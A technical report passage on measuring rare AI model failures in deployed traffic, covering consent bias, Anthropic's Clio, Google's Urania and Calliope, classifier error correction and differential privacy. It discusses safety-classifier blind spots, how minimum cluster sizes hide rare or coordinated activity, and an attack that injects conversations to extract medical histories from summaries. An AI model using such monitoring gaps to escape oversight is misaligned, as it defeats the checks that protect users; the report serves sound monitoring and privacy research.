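Let d be the share of deployment traffic from users who decline to share. Let r_C be the failure rate in the traffic of those who consent, and r_N the rate in the traffic of those who don't. The overall rate is

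r = (1 − d) r_C + d r_N,

and subtracting it from r_C gives the error of a sample that contains only consenting users:

r_C − r = d (r_C − r_N).

If the failure rate is estimated only from users who consent to share their conversations, the error equals the share of traffic from users who decline multiplied by the difference in failure rates between the two groups. Suppose 20% of traffic comes from users who decline, and the model fails in 0.06% of responses to them and 0.02% of responses to consenting users. The overall failure rate is then 0.028%, which is 0.008 percentage points, or 40%, higher than the rate in the consenting sample.

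The share d refers to traffic, not people. If the 5% of users who decline write 20% of the messages, d is 20%.

### Patients who refuse to share their records

Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias directly, because a hospital may hold records for patients who never agreed to research. In New Zealand, a breast cancer registry required written consent until an ethics review removed the rule, which allowed researchers to compare women who had consented with women who had not. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023), a review of 15 studies, reports that 10.4% of the women with invasive cancer had not consented, though some of them may never have received the form. Cancer had spread to other organs in 13% of the women who had not consented and in 3% of those who had.

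The formula gives an overall rate of about 4%. A registry limited to consenting patients would show 3% and so understate the rate by about a quarter, even though nine in ten women had agreed to take part. AI failures are also uncommon and may be concentrated among people who don't share their conversations.

*REPRESENT* reports a difference in the other direction at a Swiss hospital, which wrote to 44,819 former patients asking for general consent to research. The 23% who signed were older than those who never replied (median age 54 against 44) and had more coexisting illnesses. The New Zealand sample therefore looked too healthy and the Swiss one too sick, so a researcher who knows only that people who consent are unusual can't tell which way to correct the result.

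How researchers ask also matters. The review by de Man and colleagues includes an Australian trial that randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to one of two requests to link their children's vaccination and hospital records.

| Request | Consented | Differences between mothers who consented and the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in: reply to agree | 21.3% | Consenting mothers were older, better educated and had higher incomes |
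| Opt-out: reply to refuse | 95.6% | No significant difference in age, education or income |

The 444 mothers in the opt-in group who didn't consent never replied, and none of them refused. Much of what looks like a privacy preference under an opt-in rule may therefore reflect people not reading the request. Across the 13 studies in the review that used only opt-in, 84% of people agreed overall, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%.

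Studying only people who consent can also create differences that don't exist in the full data. In *The impact of consent on observational research*, Macleod and Watt (2008) repeated their analysis of the records of 421 women with breast cancer in affluent and deprived parts of Glasgow, using only the 177 who had answered a later questionnaire. They assumed that these women would also have consented to the use of their records. In this smaller group, 51% of the women from deprived areas had received radiotherapy, compared with 31% of those from affluent areas. In the full data, the figures were 41% and 37%, and the difference was not significant.

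The smaller group also contained none of the women with advanced or metastatic cancer, who made up 12% of the original patients. Macleod and Watt call this a hypothetical worst case. They sent the questionnaire only to women with operable cancer whose doctors confirmed that they were alive and well, so most of the missing women never had a chance to decline.

### Web users who decline tracking

Evidence from websites is closer to AI chat, because users make the choice through a setting on a screen. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, many European sites began asking visitors whether they would accept cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2022) used data from a company that predicts purchases on travel websites to compare the change in major European countries with the change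 over the same period in countries without the GDPR.

The number of cookies fell by about 12.5%. Among the remaining visitors, the share the company could recognise again later rose by 8%, and advertisers paid more for each of them. One explanation is that occasional visitors trusted the sites less and declined more often. Another is that people who used to delete their cookies, and so were counted as new visitors each time, now opted out, which removed those duplicate visitors from the data. Aridor and colleagues think the higher advertising prices fit the second explanation better. If so, part of the apparent difference between consenting and other users came from how the company counted people.

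Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, studied 1,084 firms that use Adobe's analytics service. Recorded page views and revenue from EU users both fell by 12%, partly because firms lost business and partly because some activity went unrecorded. *Balancing act*, Goldberg's summary for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that page views and revenue per visit rose among the users who remained. It puts non-consent between 0.6% and 11.7%. The top of that range is almost twenty times the bottom, so the researchers could not estimate d precisely from the remaining data.

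### What is known about AI chat users

An AI company is better placed to measure d, because it has to store each account's opt-out setting to obey it. It could count the messages from accounts that opted out without reading them. But neither of OpenAI's studies reports what share of ChatGPT traffic the consent filter removed, or compares people who switch off model improvement with those who leave it on. Zhao and colleagues don't say how many visitors left at WildChat's consent screens. So these studies give neither d nor r_N for any AI chat service.

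The medical and web figures suggest that refusal is often below about 12% when sharing is the default. They can't establish the rate for chatbot conversations, because a chat about a marriage or an illness is more personal than a visit to a travel site. The direction of the bias is just as uncertain. People who opt out might be lawyers and programmers protecting routine work, on which the model seldom fails. They might also be in distress or want help with something harmful.

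OpenAI's results give some reason to think that a change of users has a limited effect. WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's in country, interests and period, yet the average error was only 2.44×. People who refuse to share their conversations may differ from ChatGPT's other users less than WildChat's users do. However, WildChat's users all agreed to publication, so the result can't rule out that people who would refuse are very different.

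### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Even with millions of consenting conversations, a developer's estimate can be wrong because a minority of users decline to share. In the example above, the true rate is 0.028%, but the rate among consenting users is 0.02%. The table shows what the developer would typically find as it examines more responses to consenting users.

| Responses examined | Failures found | 95% range for the failure rate | Includes the true 0.028%? |
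|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.002% to 0.072% | Yes |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.012% to 0.031% | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.017% to 0.023% | No |
| 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.019% to 0.021% | No |

A larger sample narrows the range but doesn't reduce the bias, which stays at 0.008 points because neither d nor the difference between the groups depends on the sample size. The largest sample therefore gives the developer a precise result that is too low, without the wide range that shows how uncertain the small sample's result is.

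The bias can also be expressed as a sample size. If r is the rate being estimated, a random sample of n responses from all users has a typical error of about √(r/n). At a rate of 0.028%, that error equals the bias of 0.008 percentage points when n is about 44,000. Even an unlimited number of responses from consenting users would therefore give an estimate no more accurate than 44,000 responses drawn at random from all users.

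More data helps correct for differences that the developer can see. If people who decline write more often in Portuguese, for example, a large sample may contain enough Portuguese chats for the developer to give those chats extra weight. This works only if the model fails at the same rate for Portuguese speakers who consent and those who decline, which the developer can't check using only chats from people who consent.

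Lowering d reduces the bias itself. Suppose an AI company had the Australian trial's consent rates and its model failed three times as often for people who don't consent. The true failure rate would be about 2.6 times the measured one under opt-in, and about 1.1 times under opt-out. The real gain would probably be smaller, because most non-consenters under opt-in never answered and may be fairly typical, whereas someone who searches through the settings to opt out may have an unusual reason. An opt-out default also falls short of the GDPR's standard for consent, so a developer in Europe would need another legal basis for using the less biased sample.

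## Evidence from usage summaries written by language models

When a developer's staff aren't allowed to read certain chats, the developer can still study them by having a language model read them and report only totals and short descriptions. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

A tool that summarizes usage with a language model can cover people whom a replay study leaves out. When Anthropic ran a pilot with outside researchers in 2026, it limited the sample of Claude Code sessions to consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such limit for ordinary Claude.ai chats, so those samples probably include people who refused that use of their data. The published results leave out business customers, since they exclude Team, Enterprise and API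 traffic. The developer still needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

### How Clio turns chats into summaries

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations, and a model answers set questions about each one. The answers are called facets. Some are numbers or categories, such as the language of the chat. Others are a sentence or two, for example about what the user wanted, which the model has instructions to write without names or other identifying details.
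2. A program turns each written answer into an embedding and sorts the embeddings into clusters of similar answers.
3. The system drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A stronger model reads 50 answers from each remaining cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

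Analysts see each cluster's description and size. In a trial on 5,000 conversations, the privacy checker found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The checker is also a language model, though it was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it skips the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to accounts. These runs also include some API traffic, but not traffic from trusted organisations with zero data retention. One run exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. So Anthropic's safety staff can learn more from Clio than its published results show.

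### What the 94% accuracy figure measures

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 synthetic conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a further 19,488 synthetic conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about these subjects, which also made the test conversations worse. Human reviewers checked summaries of 200 real chats and judged 96% of them accurate.

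An accuracy of 94% is good enough for measuring large categories, but it is little evidence that small ones are measured well. Suppose a topic makes up 1% of traffic, and Clio recognises 94% of those chats but also wrongly assigns 1% of other chats to the topic. The measured share is then 1.9%, almost double the true share. The test topics made up 5% of the synthetic data on average, so the test could hardly reveal this problem.

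The test also measured topics, but a failure rate depends on how the model behaved. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns readers not to cite the published accuracy figures for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, because nobody validated the tool on those questions.

### Gaps in the existing safety classifiers

Clio has been more useful for finding possible errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from the autumn of 2024 and had a model score each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed showed where the classifiers might be wrong.

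The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of chats in a cluster about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged harmless chats about CVs, computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

The results show that a classifier's error rate can vary a great deal from one kind of chat to another, which matters for anyone trying to correct for those errors. The 31% isn't the classifiers' detection rate, since some of the role-play may have been within the rules. A request the classifiers missed isn't necessarily a failure by the model, which may have refused it.

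### What a minimum cluster size hides

Tamkin and colleagues don't give Clio's minimum cluster size. They also withhold the number of clusters, because it would help attackers work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of Clio's privacy, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep.

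With a minimum of 50 chats per cluster, a failure that occurs 20 times in a million chats never appears as its own cluster. The 20 chats either disappear with a small cluster or end up in a larger one whose description fits most of its chats. A failure must occur at a rate of at least 50/n to form its own cluster in a sample of n chats. The table applies this threshold to the GPT-5.4 failure rates that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT, counting each failed response as one chat. Each study in Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 chats.

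| Failure | Rate | Expected in 250,000 chats | Expected in 1,000,000 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0037% | 9 | 37 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0114% | 29 | 114 |
| Violence | 0.0137% | 34 | 137 |
| Hate | 0.0390% | 98 | 390 |
| Harassment | 0.0634% | 159 | 634 |
| Sexual content | 0.1102% | 276 | 1,102 |

Only three of the six failures would reach 50 cases in the smaller sample. Even those might not appear, because Clio usually groups chats by what the user wanted, so the 159 cases of harassment could be spread over clusters about school, politics and fiction. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to protect privacy. With a minimum of 500, none of the six would appear in a sample of 250,000.

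Asking a yes-or-no question about every chat avoids the problem of scattered cases, because the system counts the answers. Anthropic suppresses small counts here too, but a suppressed count still provides some information. If the system hid the count because there were fewer than 50 cases in a million chats, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.0062%. The bound doesn't hold if the system hid the count because too few accounts were involved, since one account can produce thousands of chats. The bound also covers only cases the model recognised.

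Outside researchers see slightly less than Anthropic does. Before sharing the pilot's results, Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, representing 3% to 4.3% of the conversations. It kept most of the descriptions of misuse but redacted information about how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The model is especially likely to have failed in the chats those redactions cover.

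### How a question can create a problem

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot, in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR wrote their own questions for the tool. Answers depend heavily on how a question is worded, and mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the chats. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the prompt was badly phrased.

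Questions about harm are especially likely to produce misleading results. A model that must name a problem in every conversation will name one, however small, which makes ordinary chats look faulty. The instructions for naming clusters also favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a cluster of users who received correct answers without caveats may get a title about overconfidence. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to make strong claims about how common a harm is. It recommends using a classifier with fixed options, including "nothing notable", and using clusters only to show what each category contains.

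### Measuring harmful conversations on Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, took roughly that approach. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, or to make judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values.

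A small model first removed chats with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and chats in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several scales as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, "severe" means that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, which is close to this report's definition of a failure.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated 0.076% of conversations as severe on that scale. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. The researchers think this figure is probably a minimum because people don't always return to report what they did. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on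 software development, which accounted for about 40% of traffic.

With 1.5 million chats, the 95% range for sampling error around 0.076% is only about 0.072% to 0.080%, but errors by the models could be far larger. The first filter kept almost 90% of the relevant chats in a validation test, so the true rate could be about a tenth higher. The researchers report that over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but a classifier that rated every moderate case as severe would also pass that test. The study's clusters of moderate and severe false-belief cases covered 7,200 conversations, of which at most about 1,140 were rated severe. If Claude had rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, more than half of the severe ratings would be wrong.

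Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't give high-precision estimates. The comparison between relationship advice and software is more reliable than the 0.076% figure, because errors would have to differ greatly between the two topics to produce a gap that large.

The researchers wanted to follow the rates from late 2024 to late 2025, but Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary chats that long, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Moderate and severe cases became more common, particularly after May 2025. The increase could come from the models, from users' growing willingness to confide, or from a change in who leaves ratings, but the researchers can't distinguish these explanations with this data.

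### OpenAI's figures on mental health

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many people show signs of a mental-health emergency or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

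The share of users is larger because one message in a week is enough to count a person. The definitions for suicide also differ, since the user figure requires explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

These numbers are shares of what users wrote, not rates of model failure. For the model's responses, OpenAI gives only relative changes. Responses that fell short of its standards became about 65% less common in conversations about suicide and in difficult ones about psychosis and mania, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. In a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's responses met the standard. Multiplying the remaining 9% by the 0.05% of messages would be wrong, because this is another deliberately hard test.

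Experts don't fully agree on what counts as a failure. Clinicians who rated responses in serious mental-health situations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If an automated grader matched one clinician perfectly, its ratings would differ from another clinician's on about a quarter of such responses.

OpenAI compares its detection problem to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill and a test is right 99% of the time, it will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, but it doesn't publish the error rates behind its figures. If its system wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, false alarms alone would produce the 0.01% rate it reports for psychosis and mania.

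### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

If the developer knows how often its classifier is wrong, it can correct the result. Let a be the share of chats that the classifier flags and r the true failure rate. Let s be the classifier's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and e its false-positive rate, the share of harmless chats that it flags by mistake. Flags come from both sources, so

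a = s r + e (1 − r),

and solving for r gives

r = (a − e) / (s − e).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of chats, its false-positive rate is 0.03% and its sensitivity is 80%. The true failure rate is then (0.05% − 0.03%) / (80% − 0.03%), or about 0.025%, half the share it flagged. In a million chats, the classifier catches 200 of the 250 failures and also flags 300 harmless chats.

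For rare failures, the false-positive rate matters most. With the same 0.05% flagged and the same sensitivity, the corrected rate could be almost anything:

| False-positive rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0625% |
| 0.01% | 0.050% |
| 0.03% | 0.025% |
| 0.05% | 0% |

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% correctly classifies 99.95% of harmless chats, but its flags would be no evidence that the model ever fails. Sensitivity has a smaller effect. If it were 50% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise from 0.025% to 0.040%.

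A weak classifier also magnifies errors in the other numbers, because the formula divides by s − e, which is small when sensitivity is low. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction then becomes unstable and the range around the estimate can widen sharply. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions for real customers, the grader recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. By the paper's rough calculation, if such a grader flags one response in ten, the true rate is between 29% and 56%.

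In one part of that study, the grader flagged nothing, so the formula had nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate, which is right when the grader's sensitivity is unknown. If the developer knows the sensitivity is 20%, n random chats without a flag still give an upper bound on the true rate of about 15/n, five times the usual 3/n.

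### How many chats somebody has to read

To measure the error rates, people have to read chats and decide which ones contain failures. By the 3/n rule, showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless chats with no false flags. At two minutes per chat, people would spend 1,000 hours reading private conversations. Clio is designed to avoid such reading, and privacy rules restrict it.

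Developers can measure false positives with less reading, because only flagged chats can be false alarms. In the example, the developer could run the classifier on a million chats and read only the 500 it flagged. Under the consumer terms described earlier, staff may read flagged chats to enforce the rules, but that doesn't automatically permit reading them for research. Under zero data retention, there may be no chats left to read.

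Reading the flagged chats doesn't reveal which failures the classifier missed. In the example, it missed 50 failures among 999,500 unflagged chats, or about one in 20,000. Someone who read 30,000 of the unflagged chats at random would expect to find one or two failures, far too few to tell a sensitivity of 80% from one of 60%. The developer can test the classifier on synthetic failures, but real ones may be harder to spot.

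The chats that people check must also resemble those the classifier will measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that error rates from a convenient set of examples can make the correction wrong, and recommends drawing the validation set by the same sampling method as the main data. Sharma and colleagues validated their ratings on English-language chats from the thumbs data and included extra severe cases to have enough to examine. Their results are therefore a poor guide to false positives in ordinary traffic. Checking a classifier on WildChat avoids the privacy problem but measures errors on WildChat's mix of subjects.

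### Can the summaries leak private details?

The case for these tools depends on their summaries being safe to share. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then checked whether they appeared in descriptions of conversation clusters. When the descriptions quoted example chats, planted strings appeared in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. When Mehta required at least 25 conversations per cluster and used software to delete identifying strings, none appeared, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

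The result of 50 out of 52 doesn't apply directly to Clio, which is instructed to paraphrase and leave out identifying details. The result of zero offers only limited reassurance, because the software had patterns for recognising the planted strings. It would have missed a description such as "the only dentist in the village". The loss of 22 clusters matters for safety because rare failures are most likely to be in small clusters.

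Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's design against an attack. They ran a local copy on synthetic medical chats mixed with real chats from WildChat, and assumed an attacker who could add conversations to the data and read the published summaries. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker recovered the person's medical history from up to 65% of the target chats and was almost never wrong when it claimed a result. Fewer targets were vulnerable when the system analysed more chats, such as 100,000. The model that checks summaries for private information missed major leaks.

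The researchers reported the problem to Anthropic, which questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice but acknowledged the general risk. The company said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to the system.

In 2026 Anthropic also commissioned an outside audit of the pilot's results. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits and the clusters it was about to publish. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic therefore plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes.

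The dispute is over attackers who add their own conversations. Anthropic judged this attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act, and the added conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and pass several rounds of review. Outside researchers don't run the tool themselves, and Anthropic tries their questions on WildChat first.

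Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. They argue that opening the tool to outside researchers gives those researchers, or people they know, a motive and advance knowledge of a study. Privacy then depends on how hard it is to insert a very large number of conversations, perhaps millions, and they cite claims that malicious users already do this routinely.

The two results are compatible, because the auditors looked for people in finished summaries and the attack requires somebody to interfere before the summaries are finished. Anthropic's argument about random sampling is strong for any particular person. If Anthropic draws 250,000 chats from, say, 100 million, a given chat has a one in 400 chance of being in the sample, and an outsider can't change that. The argument is weaker if an attacker would accept any of several thousand targets. No outside team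 has reported testing the attack on the live system, so its real success rate is unknown.

Annamalai and colleagues doubt that better filters will be enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Clio doesn't offer one, though a rival system called Urania does. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees and found them difficult to apply to a tool that writes free text.

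## Usage statistics with a formal privacy guarantee

Clio lacks differential privacy (DP), a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can change what a system publishes. Google has built several DP-based tools for studying AI use. The limit comes from random noise, so it holds even if a language model inside one of these tools fails to remove a name.

### What differential privacy promises

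Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation. A system M reads a dataset and publishes a result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition: M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, so the guarantee rules out very little.

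The simplest example is a noisy count. Suppose 200 conversations concern self-harm, or 201 if a particular person's chat is in the data. The system adds a random whole number k, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|), and publishes 203. The system drew 3 if the true count was 200, or 2 if the true count was 201, and drawing 2 is e^ε times as likely as drawing 3. At ε = 1, an outsider who thought it 50% likely that the chat was in the data can raise that estimate to at most 73%.

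A count for a label fixed in advance needs no δ, but δ matters when the labels come from the conversations themselves, because publishing a label found in only one conversation reveals that the conversation is in the data. The remedy is to publish a label only if its noisy count passes a threshold. With ε = 1, δ at one in a million and up to five keywords per conversation, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 66. A keyword found in 50 conversations then has about a 2% chance of being published, and one found in 100 is almost always published. A failure that nobody has named in advance must therefore be fairly common before its label is likely to be published.

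Even after names are removed, someone who knows a person may be able to identify them by combining details such as age and gender. When Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's first step with Claude models, the user's gender remained in 53% of the individual summaries and age in 22%. Clio's privacy checker missed these details partly because it classified them as common demographic information. Differential privacy makes no assumption about what an attacker knows, so its guarantee would hold even if the attacker had written every other conversation in the dataset. A minimum cluster size gives no such protection, because an attacker can fill the cluster with fake chats.

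The definition limits probabilities but doesn't make identification impossible. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines to help organisations assess claims about differential privacy, such as a vendor's promise that nobody in a database can be re-identified.

### One conversation or one user

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, known as the protected unit. If a system protects single conversations at ε = 1 and someone has 20 conversations about the same illness, the guarantee for that person's whole history can weaken to ε = 20, a factor of almost 500 million.

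To protect a whole user, a system has to cap what each user contributes. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) adds up each user's records and scales down any total above a fixed limit. With a limit of one, a user with 500 conversations counts no more than a user with one, so the statistic is closer to an average over users than to a share of traffic. If heavy users meet more failures than others, a capped failure rate will be too low.

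### How Urania writes summaries from noisy counts

Urania, from Google Research, groups and describes conversations much as Clio does, but every result that depends on the data passes through noise.

1. As in Clio, the system summarises each conversation and turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private clustering algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar embeddings. The system assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
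3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters that fall below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
5. A model writes a title and description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

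The privacy costs of separate looks at the same data add up, so the total is

ε = ε(clustering) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords).

The keyword counts use ε of the privacy budget only once, however many clusters there are, because each conversation belongs to one cluster. Writing the summaries uses no more of the budget, since processing an already private result can't make it less private. The list of keywords also uses none if it comes from public data such as WildChat, but it uses an additional share if it comes from the private conversations.

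Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and compared it with a simplified version of Clio that has no formal privacy guarantee. The totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| Paper's name for the setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Share of the non-private topics recovered | How often an AI judge preferred the private summary |
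|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | No limit | 90.7% | Not tested |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% | 64% |

Even the "high privacy" setting has a total ε of 5, which corresponds to a factor of about 148, and at that setting Urania lost more than nine in ten topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to about 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by 11% while topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering drops certain kinds of conversation, but they can't tell which. This is a serious gap for safety work because the missing kinds could be the unusual ones where models fail.

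The judge's preferences look more encouraging. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) suggests that general, frequent keywords make the summaries more concise and focused. But both kinds of summary were poor, averaging below 1.4 when a judge scored them separately from 1 to 5. The published examples favour the non-private version. In one chat, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private pipeline filed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

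Liu and colleagues attribute this kind of error to the fixed keyword list, which may not contain a word like "Russian". The same error would occur with a new type of failure. When calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, nobody would have had a keyword for it, and Urania would probably have described those chats as about arithmetic or web search.

### Attacks on Urania

The evidence from attacks is weaker than the mathematical guarantee. Liu and colleagues made sets of about 100 invented conversations, and half of the sets included one conversation on a sensitive medical topic. They then tested whether an attack could identify those sets from the published summaries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private pipeline. Knop and Liu call this evidence of significantly stronger protection. But with 200 runs,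 chance typically moves such a score by about 0.04, which may explain the difference.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their much stronger attack on a worst-case version of Urania, whose keyword list was the list of diseases the attacker was looking for. They measured how often the attack was right when it named a disease.

| Models running the system | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
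| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

At ε = 25 the formal limit is a factor of about 72 billion, which is no protection on paper. The noise still helped, because Urania sometimes published a disease that nobody in the cluster had, and the attacker couldn't tell which ones were real. Annamalai and colleagues chose these large values for comparison with Clio and consider them inadequate for real use. They also assumed that each user contributes one conversation. (One of them, Peter Kairouz of Google, is also an author of the Urania paper.)

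### Private topics without clustering

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Urania that Google researchers published in October 2026, avoids the step where Urania loses most by dropping the embeddings and the private clustering. A model extracts keywords from each document, the system releases noisy counts of the common ones, and a model proposes topics from those counts. A model then sorts the documents into the topics, and the process repeats within each topic. When the noise removes most of the keywords, the topics become broader. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The list can then look plausible even if nobody discussed those topics, so evidence that people did has to come from the noisy topic sizes.

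Cohen and colleagues compared Calliope and Urania at ε of 0.1, 1 and 10. Judges matched documents to Calliope's topic descriptions more accurately than to Urania's, even though Urania had twice the total privacy budget. Urania's performance fell quickly at small ε. However, the test data consisted of short queries, tweets, film reviews and news stories, not long chatbot conversations. Calliope also still protects one document at a time.

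### Labelling data inside protected hardware

The noise in Urania and Calliope protects people's privacy from readers of the published results, but the company running the system still holds the conversations. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep data from the company too. It is a protected area of a computer, with memory that the processor encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read it. It can also prove to other computers which program it is running.

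*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) introduces a Google system that combines trusted execution environments (TEEs) with differential privacy. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) is the technical paper describing how the system works.

1. A phone selects data and obtains an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a TEE. The phone checks that the service's software appears in a public log that nobody can secretly alter.
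2. The phone encrypts the data and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the upload, the values of ε and δ, and how many times the upload may contribute to a result.
3. The key service gives decryption keys only to programs in TEEs that match the policy.
4. Inside a TEE, a language model answers a set question about each upload, such as its topic. The system resets the model after each one.
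5. Another program counts the answers and adds noise. Only the noisy counts leave the protected hardware.

The key service also records how much of the privacy budget each analysis has used. The company can't wipe that record to reset the budget, because doing so would also destroy the keys.

The code is public, so anyone can compile it and compare the result with the fingerprint in the log. Outsiders can confirm which programs may open the data and how much noise those programs must add. But the access policy doesn't specify the question or the prompt that the language model receives, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the question is. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a talk by Google engineer Tandon, sums up the design as "Any prompt in, DP Histogram out". If Google published a failure rate from this system, an auditor could verify that it was private but not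 that the model had graded the responses sensibly.

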